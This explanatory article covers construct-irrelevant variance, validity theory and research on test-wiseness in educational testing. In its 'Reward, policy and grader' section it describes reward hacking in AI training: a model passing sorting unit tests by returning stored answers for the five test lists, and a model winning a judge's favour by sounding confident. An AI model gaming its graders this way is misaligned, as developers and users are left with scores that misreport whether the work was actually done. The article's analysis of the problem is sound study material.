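# Construct-irrelevant variance and the exploitation of graders

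## What is construct-irrelevant variance, and how does it differ from construct underrepresentation?

In educational and psychological testing, construct-irrelevant variance means systematic differences in test scores that come from something other than the attribute the testers want to measure. For example, if a history test's questions are written in difficult prose, a student who reads poorly will score lower than a better reader who knows the same amount of history, and the gap will recur each time they take the test.

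Testing specialists recognize two basic threats to the meaning of a score. One is construct-irrelevant variance, and the other is construct underrepresentation, the failure of a test to cover important parts of the attribute. The distinction comes from work on examinations and questionnaires, but it has a newer application in artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models by scoring their output, and a model's score can rise either because it has become better at the task or because it has learned the grader's habits.

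### Construct, score and validity

A construct is the characteristic that a test's designers set out to measure, such as reading ability, anxiety or mathematics achievement. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they rely on scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used "score" broadly to mean any coding or summary of regularities in performance, whether on a test or in a portfolio, a work sample or a set of ratings. He also included measures that do not describe individual people, such as school dropout rates and the quality of artistic products. By this definition, the number that an automatic checker gives a computer program is also a score, and the same questions about validity apply to it.

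Construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation make sense only if a score is distinct from the construct it is meant to measure. Strict operationism holds that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Intelligence would then be whatever the intelligence test measures, and nothing that affected the score could count as irrelevant. Messick rejected this view and treated each measure as one of many possible indicators of the construct. Testers can therefore compare a score with other indicators that should agree with it and with measures of rival constructs that should not.

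Validity concerns what a score means. According to the education researcher Lorrie Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), testers from 1920 to 1950 judged a test by its correlation with an outside criterion, such as job performance. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates." Professional standards published in 1954 listed four kinds of validity for different aims of testing, and a 1966 revision cut the list to three. By the time Shepard wrote, theorists mostly agreed that there was only one kind and treated the older ones as types of evidence for it.

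In the unified view, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores rather than to the test itself. Lee Cronbach wrote in 1971, in a line that Shepard quotes, that one validates "not a test, but an interpretation of data". One reason is that the same scores can support one conclusion and fail to support another. A mathematics score might be used to place a student in a course, to certify that the student has mastered a curriculum, or to predict success at college, and evidence for one of these uses does little to support the others. Shepard gives the example of readiness tests, which some schools use to decide which children should wait a year before regular kindergarten. If low scorers do go on to struggle at school, that supports using the scores to predict difficulty, but the decision to delay kindergarten also needs evidence that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than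 they would have done without it. The comparative studies that Shepard cites found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm.

Messick pointed out that scores depend on the people who answer and the setting in which they answer, as well as on the questions, so an interpretation that holds for one group may fail for another. He therefore defined validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. That judgment can change as evidence comes in. Calling a test "valid" is harmless shorthand as long as everyone knows which interpretation it refers to.

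### Too narrow and too broad

According to Messick, construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the assessment is too broad, so that scores contain what he called "excess reliable variance". Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. The excess variance comes from something other than the construct, and it is reliable because the same differences would reappear on a second testing, unlike differences due to luck.

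Messick traced the excess variance to other constructs, such as reading skill in a history test, and to the method of measurement itself. Under method he included propensities to guess and response sets, which are habits of answering, such as agreeing with most statements on a questionnaire whatever their content. Guessing produces both random error and irrelevant variance. Whether a particular guess is correct is a matter of luck, which tends to even out over many questions, but willingness to guess is a stable trait. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a student who always guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable student who leaves blanks, and will tend to do so again the next year.

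In Messick's view, both threats operate in all assessments. Reducing one can increase the other, so designers usually have to balance them. For example, a multiple-choice reading test doesn't measure whether students can explain a story in their own words. Switching to written answers would cover more of the construct, but scores would then also depend on writing skill, a problem Shepard mentions for this kind of test.

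The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the testing profession's own code, keeps Messick's two terms. Three organizations produce it together: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition defines construct underrepresentation as the degree to which a test misses important aspects of its construct, and construct-irrelevance as the degree to which processes foreign to the test's purpose affect the scores. It also gives them plainer names, construct deficiency and construct contamination. An anxiety questionnaire is deficient if it covers bodily reactions but nothing of what people think or feel, and contaminated if some respondents habitually play down their anxiety. A children's reading test can likewise be deficient because it has too few kinds of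 passage, or contaminated because scores depend on whether a child already knows the subject of the passage. Graders can also contaminate scores, for example when neat handwriting sways a judge who should be marking only the content of an essay.

According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition is still current, and the three bodies made it free to read in March 2021. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the group in charge of revising it, and AERA and NCME were still inviting comment on proposed changes at AERA's 2026 meeting. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI topics, including machine learning and automation. The fifth edition of the field's main handbook, *Educational Measurement*, came out in December 2025,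 according to NCME's *Fifth Edition of Educational Measurement Published*. Messick's long 1989 chapter, the source of much of the current vocabulary, appeared in the third edition.

### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant difficulty" for cases where something extraneous in a task makes it harder for some people. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Poor readers and students with limited English then get "invalidly low" scores, which understate what they know. Such difficulty is a major source of unfairness when it affects one group more than another. Analysts look for it with studies of differential item functioning, which use statistics to find questions on which people of equal ability but from different groups perform differently.

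Whether the reading demand is irrelevant depends on how the score is used. Suppose an employer uses the subject test only to predict performance in a job that requires both the knowledge and the reading. Messick noted that reading skill is then part of what the employer wants to know. It contaminates the score when someone interprets the score as a measure of subject knowledge alone. People often disagree about where the construct ends, a question Messick called "tricky and contentious".

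Construct-irrelevant easiness is the opposite case, in which something extraneous makes the task easier for some people. Messick's examples include a sight-reading exercise, in which a musician has to play an unfamiliar score. If one candidate has already practiced the chosen piece for years, that candidate earns a high mark without sight-reading. Messick also included clues in the wording or format of questions that let people answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Psychologists call the ability to use such clues test-wiseness. He thought the danger was especially great in realistic simulations of real-world tasks, which contain many contextual clues, only some of which are relevant to the construct.

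Construct-irrelevant easiness is probably harder to notice than construct-irrelevant difficulty. A candidate who benefits from already knowing the piece has no reason to complain about the test, unlike a student whose poor reading lowers her score.

### What a score contains

A simple equation keeps these parts in order:

observed score = construct part + irrelevant systematic part + random error

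The construct part of a score comes from the person's standing on the construct. The irrelevant part lowers the score of someone who meets irrelevant difficulty and raises the score of someone who benefits from irrelevant easiness. Random error covers everything that changes from one sitting to the next, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep.

Suppose Ana knows enough history to score 70 on a test and Ben knows enough to score 62. The test is wordy, so Ana, who reads slowly, loses 10 points, and Ben, who reads very well, gains 4. On the first day, Ana loses another point to bad luck and Ben gains 2 from good luck, so she scores 59 and he scores 68. On a second day, she gains 2 points from good luck and he loses 1 to bad luck, so she scores 62 and he scores 65. Ben ranks higher on both days, even though Ana knows more history.

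Reliability is the statistic that reports this kind of agreement. In classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of testing, an observed score is the sum of a "true score" and an error, and the true score is the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the procedure. The name misleads. Repetition averages out luck and leaves everything systematic in place, so Ana's true score on the wordy test is 60, her 70 points of history minus the 10 she loses to the reading. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. In terms of the three parts, and as long as the parts are uncorrelated, that gives

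reliability = (construct variance + irrelevant variance) / total variance

The irrelevant variance sits in the numerator. Anyone who computes reliability counts it as signal.

Invented figures can illustrate how large this effect can be. They compare a long, wordy history test with a short quiz in plain language, both taken by the same students.

| | Wordy test | Plain quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from history knowledge | 50 | 50 |
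| Variance from reading skill | 40 | 0 |
| Variance from random error | 10 | 25 |
| Total variance | 100 | 75 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of score with history knowledge | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The plain quiz measures history knowledge better than the wordy test, although the wordy test looks far better by the usual standard of reliability (0.90 against 0.67). (With uncorrelated parts, the correlation in the last row is the square root of the construct's share of the total variance, which is 50/100 for the wordy test and 50/75 for the quiz.) More testing widens the gap. If the teacher averages four equivalent versions of each test, the variance from random error falls to a quarter. The wordy test's reliability rises to 0.97, but its correlation with history knowledge rises only from 0.71 to 0.74 and cannot exceed 0.75 however many versions are added. The quiz's correlation rises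 from 0.82 to 0.94 because random error is its only source of unwanted variance.

Agreement between markers has the same weakness. Two markers who both like neat handwriting will give similar marks to the same essays, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are marking well.

An outside criterion offers some protection, but it can mislead when it shares a flaw with the test, because the shared flaw raises the correlation between them. Shepard retells an example from the psychologist Robert Guion in which arm length correlates with how fast people pack goods on an assembly line, but only because of how far they happened to sit from the materials.

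Constructs and contaminants also tend to be correlated, which makes the contamination harder to detect. Good readers, for example, often know more history because they have read more of it. If reading skill and history knowledge correlate at 0.5 among the students who take the wordy test, the correlation between score and history knowledge rises from 0.71 to 0.85. That is higher than the plain quiz's correlation, even though the questions on the wordy test have not changed. The wordy test keeps this advantage only while reading skill and history knowledge stay correlated. If the students took a year of reading lessons and studied no history, their scores would rise without any gain in their knowledge of history.

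Construct underrepresentation shrinks what the construct part of the equation covers, without changing the irrelevant part or the random error. Suppose knowledge of history consists of knowing facts and being able to reason from documents, and the two vary equally and are unrelated. A test of facts alone, with no random error and nothing irrelevant in it, would have a reliability of 1.00 and a correlation of 0.71 with knowledge of history as a whole. The wordy test in the table has the same correlation, so nobody could tell from the correlation alone whether the testers should add something to the test or take something out.

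Some irrelevant gains add no variance. If a leaked question gives every student the same five extra points, the differences between students, their ranking and the reliability of the scores stay the same, but every score is five points too high. This hardly matters when comparing students within one class on one day, but it matters a good deal when comparing this year's average with last year's, or scores with a fixed pass mark.

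### A causal account of validity

Some theorists reject the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. They argued that the prevailing theory had concentrated on knowledge, meaning and correlation when it should have emphasized existence and causation.

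On this account, validity is again a property of the test itself. A thermometer responded to temperature before anyone gathered evidence that it did, so it was already valid, and the evidence only lets people know that it is. This account also excludes the consequences of testing from the definition of validity. Whether an extra year before kindergarten helps children is an important question, but the answer has no bearing on whether the readiness test measures readiness. Messick would have kept that question within validity, though he distinguished between two sources of harm there. He considered harm from an accurate description of people a problem of social policy, and harm from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance a problem of measurement.

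The causal account also gives correlations much less authority. In Guion's example, arm length does correlate with packing speed, which would satisfy Guilford's old formula, but the correlation gives no reason to think that skill at packing makes anyone's arms longer. The requirement that the attribute exist matters for constructs that a committee has put together. Messick cites "mathematical power", a construct in American content standards that combines mathematical knowledge with skill in communicating it. On Borsboom and colleagues' terms, someone has to show that mathematical power exists as an attribute beyond the knowledge and skill it combines before asking how to measure it.

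The short definition is incomplete as a tool for dealing with contamination, though, because it allows scores to have a second cause. If we grant that knowledge of history exists, the wordy history test meets the definition, since differences in that knowledge cause differences in the scores, even though differences in reading skill do too. A defender can reply that whether a test measures something is a separate question from how cleanly it does so. That seems fair, but we still need terms for discussing the second question, and Messick's vocabulary provides them.

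The causal account frames the inquiry around what produced each answer. Two students may get the same score, one through knowledge of history and the other through skill with the format. Statistics on the scores alone may never separate them, but an investigator who asks how each student arrived at their answers has a chance of doing so. Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind people's responses might provide the most illuminating evidence, and he suggested starting simply, by asking test-takers how they solved a problem or having them think aloud.

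### Reward, policy and grader

In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI models, the score drives the learning, whereas a school test mostly records what students have learned elsewhere. The model tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever earned high rewards becomes more likely. The behavior the model acquires is called its policy, which can be thought of as a rule for choosing actions in different situations. For a language model, the situation is the request and the text so far, and the action is the text it produces next. The rule is implicit in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training changes.

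The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It may be a person who rates responses, but human ratings are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human judgments, typically about which of two responses is better, and train a separate model to predict them. This reward model can score any number of new responses without further human effort. Developers can also use a language-model judge, giving a language model the response and written criteria and asking it for a grade. If a task has a checkable result, an ordinary program can grade it. The program may compare a final answer with a key, or run unit tests, which are short checks that feed chosen inputs to a piece of code and compare the outputs with the correct ones.

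In each case the developers care about a construct, such as the quality of a program or the helpfulness of an answer, and the reward is a score that stands in for it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the unit tests use five particular lists. A program that recognizes those five and returns stored answers will pass every test without sorting anything. This example involves both of Messick's threats. The five lists are too narrow a sample of what a sorting program has to do, which is construct underrepresentation. Familiarity with those lists also raises the score, which is irrelevant easiness, much as it was for the musician who had already practiced the piece.

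Reward hacking can occur even when a grader covers everything it should. A language-model judge might assess every aspect of an answer that the developers care about and still give extra points for a confident tone. A model trained on that judge's grades could earn those points by sounding confident, and adding more criteria would not prevent this as long as the judge still rewarded confidence.

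## What is test-wiseness, and is it one skill or many tricks?

Test-wiseness is the ability to use features of a test or testing situation to get a high score. Without knowing more about the subject, a test-wise student can score higher by answering every question when wrong answers aren't penalized, noticing when the correct option tends to be the longest, and saving enough time for the last page.

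Psychologists have disagreed about how much test-wiseness matters and what it is. It may be a single skill that people carry from test to test, or a collection of separate tricks, each tied to a particular weakness in the questions. If it is a collection of tricks, removing a clue defeats the trick that relied on it, but someone with a general skill would look for another clue. The same question arises for AI models that learn to exploit their graders.

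### From Thorndike to a definition

Lee Cronbach suggested in 1946 that some people acquire a systematic way of taking tests and so score higher than their knowledge warrants, according to *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003). *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) credits the psychologist R. L. Thorndike with first recognizing test-wiseness as a lasting influence on scores. In 1951 Thorndike described shrewdness about when to guess and "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". He expected both to help on a wide range of tests, especially badly constructed ones, and thought they usually made scores less valid.

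Gibb conducted the first empirical study in 1964. He defined test-wiseness more narrowly, as the ability to benefit from secondary cues in a test. He wrote 70 multiple-choice history questions, ten for each of seven cues. In some, for example, the correct option repeated a word from the question, was longer than the others, or was the only one that fitted the question grammatically. Gibb gave the test to 101 undergraduates trained in such cues and 92 who were not, and the trained group scored significantly higher.

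A year later, Millman, Bishop and Ebel published the definition that most later researchers quote. They defined test-wiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" or of the testing situation to get a high score. This is broader than Gibb's definition, since it covers things like managing time. They added that test-wiseness is logically independent of the subject knowledge that the questions are supposed to measure.

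Some later definitions differed. In 1972, Diamond and Evans tied test-wiseness to multiple-choice questions with extraneous clues. That same year, Oakland described it as a set of skills that people use to get a score that reflects the abilities being measured. Oakland's definition implies that test-wise people get accurate scores and everyone else scores too low, whereas Thorndike had worried about people scoring too high. Both happen, and the taxonomy that Millman and his co-authors published with their definition allows for both.

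### The taxonomy

Part I of the taxonomy lists strategies that work no matter who wrote the test, and Part II lists those that depend on the test's author or purpose. Yang points out that both parts include some strategies that keep people from losing marks they should have earned and others that gain them marks their knowledge alone would not earn.

| | Prevents lost marks | Wins extra marks |
|---|---|---|
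| Part I: independent of the author | Using time well, avoiding errors | Guessing, deduction |
| Part II: dependent on the author | Reading the author's intent | Using the author's habits and other cues |

The familiar time strategies are to work quickly, keep to a schedule, mark skipped questions and use any time left over to reconsider answers. To avoid errors, students should read the directions and questions carefully, ask the examiner when something is unclear, and check their work. A student who doesn't use these strategies may score below her knowledge, so lacking them is a source of construct-irrelevant difficulty.

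Guessing strategy depends on the scoring rule. If only correct answers count, the taxonomy's advice is to guess every time. Some tests deduct marks for wrong answers, commonly a third of a mark on a four-option question, so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. Even then, a student who can rule out one option gains a ninth of a mark on average by guessing among the remaining three, and one who can rule out two gains a third.

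Deduction uses the logic of the options. The simplest rule is to eliminate options known to be wrong. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the single correct answer, so a student can discard both. If two options contradict each other, at most one is correct, and a test-wise student will often bet that one of them is. Another rule is to prefer an option that includes two or more others known to be true. A student can also sometimes use information in one question to answer another.

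In Part II, reading the author's intent means answering at the level of sophistication the author expects. A physics student who accounts for air resistance in a simple question about a falling stone may lose the mark for a physically correct answer.

The remaining strategies exploit question writers' habits and slips. The correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or it may tend to appear in the middle. Words such as "always" and "never", which researchers call specific determiners, often mark a wrong option because few statements hold without exception. An option may also echo the question's wording or use familiar phrasing. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) tests a related idea, that picking the most recognizable option is a useful strategy, by comparing how often each option's content appears in large collections of text.

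The taxonomy lists several of these habits along with their opposites. An author may make the correct option longer or shorter than the others, and may include it among similar statements or keep it apart from them. A student who has learned "choose the longest" from one teacher will lose marks with a teacher who pads the wrong options. The taxonomy instead recommends finding out what each author does consistently and using it. This advice applies to any author, but the facts needed to follow it differ for each one.

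Test writers often don't notice the clues they leave in their questions. Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, gave seventh-graders a test with deliberately faulty questions, and their comments showed that they were quite proficient at working out answers from secondary clues. Teachers' comments suggested that they were unaware of providing such clues. Professional test writers make similar mistakes. Reviews that Yang cites found that other questions gave away the answers to 20% of the items in the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills and 6% of those in the Metropolitan Achievement Test, two national tests in the United States.

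### Answering without the question

People can answer some items without seeing the question. Yang reproduces an example from the early 1980s by a researcher named Smith. Its four options are all times to do something: before breakfast, on a full stomach, at mealtimes and at bedtime.

The missing question is presumably about when to take a medicine. Smith's method, convergence, is to look for features the options share and choose the option that has the most in common with the others. Here those features are eating and the time of day.

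| Option | Refers to eating | Refers to time of day | Options sharing a feature with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Before breakfast | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| B. On a full stomach | Yes | No | 2 |
| C. With meals | Yes | No | 2 |
| D. Before going to bed | No | Yes | 1 |

Only option A has both features, and it is the correct answer. The method works because question writers tend to make wrong options plausible by keeping part of the correct answer and changing the rest. The wrong options then resemble the correct answer more than they resemble one another. The item contains no obvious mistake, and Smith did not consider convergence a major flaw, but convergence can guide a shrewd test-taker just as a flaw would.

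Smith tested the idea by showing adults the options without the questions, and they chose the correct answers more often than they would have by chance. In another study, high school students taught the convergence strategy scored higher on a verbal section of the SAT, the American college admission test, than students taught other test-taking skills. In 1995 Powers and Leung gave high school seniors SAT reading questions without the passages. The students still beat chance, partly by choosing answers that were consistent across all the questions about a passage.

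Convergence may be a hard skill to measure, though. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of Health Science Students*, built a test of six test-wiseness principles for medical and nursing students. Students scored higher after instruction, which supports the idea that the test measures something teachable. But doubts remained about whether to keep the convergence items.

### How much does it raise scores?

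An experiment has to separate test-wiseness from knowledge, since good students may have more of both. In 1974 Rowley used vocabulary and mathematics items in two forms, one multiple-choice and one free-response, in which students supplied their own answers. Free-response items have no options to exploit, so they measure knowledge largely without clues. Nguyen reports that after Rowley controlled statistically for free-response scores, test-wiseness still correlated at 0.27 with multiple-choice vocabulary scores. Its correlation with multiple-choice mathematics scores was close to zero, perhaps because students can often work out a mathematical answer before they look at the options.

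Nguyen gives the vocabulary result as 7% of the variance in performance. That figure is the square of 0.27, so it is presumably a share of the variance that free-response scores don't explain. For example, if free-response scores explained 60% of the variance in multiple-choice scores, test-wiseness would account for 7% of the remaining 40%, or about 3% of the total.

Training studies measure the average gain from teaching people test-taking skills. In 1985 Samson combined 24 such studies of elementary and secondary students and found a mean effect of 0.33 standard deviations on achievement tests. A gain of that size moves an average student from the 50th to the 63rd percentile of an untrained group. Longer programs had larger effects, with a mean of 0.22 for programs of a week or less and 0.56 for those lasting five to seven weeks.

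Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, a review of 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies, mostly of college admission and English proficiency tests. Preparation raised scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). The effect was 0.35 when the preparation included test-taking skills and only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when it didn't. This is suggestive, but the whole difference shouldn't be credited to test-wiseness, because the courses differed in other ways and many also taught the subject.

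Evidence for adults is thinner. In a 1996 study that Nguyen describes, Holden gave applicants for clerical jobs two hours of instruction in test-taking skills, two hours of basic mathematics, or both. The groups' scores afterward did not differ significantly. Two hours may have been too short, or the strategies may have been poorly suited to the test.

Scruggs argued in 1985 that the importance of test-wiseness was a myth. According to Nguyen, Scruggs accepted that it had a statistically significant effect on scores but thought researchers had confused significance with practical importance, because it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Scruggs and Samson can both be right. Suppose half the students in a large class receive training that raises their scores by 0.33 standard deviations. The training then accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the class's scores and changes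 the ranking only a little. But the gain could be enough to earn a university place for a student who would otherwise fall just below the cutoff.

Teaching everyone the same strategies might reduce the unfairness. *The Effects of Test-Taking Skills and Attitudes on Validity*, a study of children in inner-city schools, set out to do this. Because differences in test-wiseness count as signal when reliability is calculated, training that evens them out and leaves random error unchanged should lower reliability, even though the scores may have become more valid. A school that judged the program by reliability could therefore wrongly conclude that it had failed.

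### The TOEFL study

How much test-wiseness can help also depends on how many exploitable questions a test contains. Yang studied this in the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which universities in North America use to assess applicants' English. In Shanghai, 390 people preparing for the exam took a practice TOEFL that had been a real exam in 1995. They also took a separate 26-question Test of Test-Wiseness on material too obscure for most of them to know.

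To find the susceptible TOEFL items, Yang and a second judge each tried to answer the listening and reading items from the options alone. They discussed their disagreements and kept only the items they agreed on. Yang then checked those judgments against the candidates' responses, looking for wrong options that unusually few people had chosen. Between 48% and 64% of the items in the two sections were susceptible by both methods.

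Candidates scored significantly higher on the susceptible items than on the others. Rogers and Bateson had found the same pattern in six school-leaving examinations in British Columbia, where 43% to 80% of the items were susceptible and average scores on them were 9.2% to 18.4% higher. Neither comparison shows how many marks came from exploiting clues, because an item with two silly options is easier for everybody, including people who rule them out through ordinary knowledge of English. The proportion of susceptible items is better read as a measure of the opportunity to exploit clues.

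The Test of Test-Wiseness measures more directly what the candidates could do. The table compares their average scores on each kind of clue with the scores expected from random choice under Yang's marking scheme. For similar and opposite options, the scheme gave a mark for choosing either of two of the four options, so random choice would earn 50%.

| Clue | Average score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
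| Absurd options to eliminate | 50% | 25% |
| Two options that mean the same | 67% | 50% |
| Two options that contradict each other | 52% | 50% |
| Words such as "always" and "never" | 29% | 25% |
| An option that resembles the question | 45% | 25% |

Yang concluded that about 70% or more of the candidates could use the first three clues. The figures support this for absurd options and, less strongly, for similar ones. For opposite options, Yang seems to have assumed that guessing would give a score of 25%. The correct figure is 50%, and the candidates did barely better than that. They also gained little from the words "always" and "never". Earlier studies had found that Chinese students in Taiwan tended to choose options containing such words, although the usual advice is to avoid them. As a group, the candidates had learned some tricks much better than others.

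### The role of partial knowledge

Millman and his co-authors called test-wiseness logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Their own taxonomy makes this hard to accept, because it includes eliminating wrong options, which requires some knowledge of why they are wrong. Rogers and Bateson took up this problem in 1991 in the study of British Columbia students that Yang later used as a model. They gave 936 twelfth-graders a test-wiseness test, then interviewed 77 of them, mostly high and low scorers, as the students thought aloud over flawed questions.

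From this work came a model of how a skilled test-taker answers a multiple-choice question. The student first tries to answer from knowledge. If that fails, a student with little test-wiseness guesses at random or leaves a blank. A test-wise student instead goes through the strategies she knows, looking for one that fits a clue in the question. If she finds one, she uses it. If she finds none, she makes an educated guess, eliminating whatever she can and choosing at random among the rest. Rogers and Bateson accordingly divided a person's correct answers into four groups:

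correct answers = from knowledge + from random guesses + from test-wise strategies + from educated guesses

Partial knowledge plays a part in the last two groups. Suppose a question asks which two powers divided newly discovered lands between them in a treaty of 1494. The options are Spain and Portugal; England and France; the United States and Canada; and the Soviet Union and China. A student who has never heard of the treaty may still know that the United States and the Soviet Union did not exist then, so she can eliminate two options. The table below gives the chance of a correct answer, depending on whether the student has this knowledge and whether she uses elimination.

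| | Can tell that two options are wrong | Has no relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates, then guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% |

Students need both knowledge of the subject and test-wiseness to improve their chances. In their interviews, Rogers and Bateson found that students with some of both did better on items susceptible to test-wiseness than students who had only one.

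This makes it hard to say how much of a score is irrelevant. The simple equation for a test score adds a construct part to an irrelevant part, but the extra 25 percentage points in the example depend on both, and no obvious rule divides them. The student arguably deserves some credit, since knowing that the Soviet Union did not exist in 1494 is historical knowledge. But a classmate who knows the same history and guesses at random gets less credit, and that difference has nothing to do with history. Yang recommends that the TOEFL's designers review the test's format if they regard test-wiseness combined with partial knowledge as irrelevant to English proficiency.

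In Shanghai, Yang asked 23 candidates with high scores on the Test of Test-Wiseness and 17 with low scores to think aloud as they answered selected TOEFL items. The test-wise candidates searched for clues more persistently and reasoned more logically. They also knew more academically, so test-wiseness alone can't explain their better results on the susceptible items.

### Stability and generality

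Thorndike thought that test-wiseness was partly a general trait and partly specific to particular kinds of tests. Later researchers tended to emphasize one or the other. In 1974 Crehan, Koehler and Slakter retested 1,049 students in grades 5 to 11 from an earlier study, using items with four kinds of clue. Yang reports that they found test-wiseness to be a stable characteristic. Average scores rose steadily from grade 5 to grade 8 and then leveled off. An eight-year follow-up in 1978 found that large differences between individuals persisted into high school.

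In 1972, Diamond and Evans concluded instead that test-wiseness was a set of specific skills. They gave 95 sixth-graders a test with five kinds of clue, and the correlations between students' scores on each kind ranged from 0.02 to 0.33. A student who noticed that the correct option was the longest wasn't much more likely than others to notice a grammatical clue.

These findings are compatible because test-wiseness can be stable without being general. It is stable if people who are good at it this year will be good at it next year, and general if people who are good at one trick tend to be good at the others. Chess and swimming ability could each be stable from year to year even if chess players were no more likely than other people to be good swimmers.

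Stable total scores on a measure of test-wiseness don't show that it is one skill. Suppose there are four unrelated tricks, so that skill at one doesn't predict skill at another. Suppose also that scores on each trick vary equally and have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the same trick a year later. The total score over all four tricks will then also have a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, even though there is no general skill. The rise in scores with age doesn't show that there is a general skill either, since children could be learning each trick separately.

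But the low correlations in the sixth-grade study are weaker evidence than they appear. Tests of single clues are short and people often guess, so the scores contain a lot of random error, which lowers correlations. In a 1970 study with students in grades 5 to 11, Slakter and colleagues found a median reliability of 0.46 for items about similar options and 0.31 for items in which an option resembled the question. Two tests with those reliabilities would have a correlation of only about 0.38 even if they measured exactly the same skill, and less reliable tests would have a lower one. The tests in the sixth-grade study could therefore have a good deal of skill in common despite correlations between 0.02 and 0.33.

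Yang's own data have this problem. The reliability of the whole 26-item test was 0.37, which implies an average correlation of about 0.02 between any two items. Yang attributes much of this to educated guessing, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the items test 26 unrelated tricks. A student who correctly eliminates two options still has to guess between the other two, and luck decides whether the skill appears in the score. Harvill's two 24-item tests were more reliable, at 0.65 each, and correlated at 0.68 with each other, although only 39 medical students took them.

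### What the factor analyses found

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many scores. In 1990 Miller, Fuqua and Fagley applied it to the scores of 181 undergraduates on Gibb's seven kinds of clue. They found two factors. One covered fairly obvious clues, such as longer options, more precise options and grammatical mismatches. The other covered subtler ones, such as absurd options and questions that give away the answers to other questions.

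Four years later, Harmon, Morse and Morse tested this result on 173 other undergraduates. Two factors had fitted the earlier data better than one, but the new data fitted both models. The two factors correlated at 0.72, so they shared about half their variance. Two kinds of clue, resemblance to the question and words like "always", did not belong clearly to any factor, possibly because scores on them were close to chance.

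Rogers and Yang later proposed an explanation for the two factors that fits the evidence on partial knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can use the obvious clues, since anyone can see which option is longest. The subtle clues require some knowledge, because a student must understand an option to see that it is absurd. If this is right, the second factor may partly reflect knowledge, and the two factors would separate kinds of information more than kinds of skill.

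Studies that define test-wiseness more broadly find more dimensions. Benson's 1985 study of 520 elementary students covered use of time, avoidance of errors and motivation as well as clues and guessing. It found four factors, whose correlations with one another ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The evidence for a single skill is also weaker outside multiple-choice tests. Stricker (1967), in *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales*, measured how well people could estimate which answers others would consider desirable, identify questions that measured the same thing, and change their scores when told to fake good or bad results. These abilities generally did not correlate with one another.

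The evidence is inconsistent on whether general intelligence is what the tricks have in common. One study found a correlation of 0.51 between test-wiseness and intelligence among third-graders and of −0.01 among sixth-graders. Diamond and Evans found moderate correlations with intelligence for three of their five clues and none for the other two. Test-wiseness generally correlates more strongly with verbal ability, as one would expect of a skill that involves reading questions closely.

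If preparation for one exam taught a general skill, it should also help on a different exam. Hao and colleagues found only four studies that measured this, for instance by testing whether preparing for one English test improved results on another. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. This fits the view that people learn tricks for a particular test, although four studies are too few to rule out a modest general gain. Students may also have learned a general skill but needed time with the new exam before they could apply it.

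### A synthesis

In 1979 Sarnacki reviewed the dispute over whether test-wiseness is a product of faulty questions or a trait of the person, and argued that it depends on both. Test-wiseness needs something to exploit, so a student who is excellent at spotting grammatical clues gains nothing from that skill on a test without them. But Sarnacki also accepted that people faced with the same faulty questions differ in how well they exploit them, and that these differences last. Yang's summary of the later research is similar. Test-wiseness seems to have several dimensions, to persist over time, and to be general across school subjects but specific to the format of the questions.

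Nguyen tried to map the dimensions of test-wiseness by asking people about the strategies they knew. She collected 85 strategies, sorted them into groups, and refined the list after having experts categorize them. After reliability and factor analyses, the questionnaire had 39 items covering 11 dimensions. These dimensions had different relationships with performance on a test of cognitive ability and with characteristics such as personality and previous training, which would be surprising if they all measured one skill. However, the number 11 partly reflects the method, since Nguyen had already sorted the strategies into 11 groups before the factor analysis.

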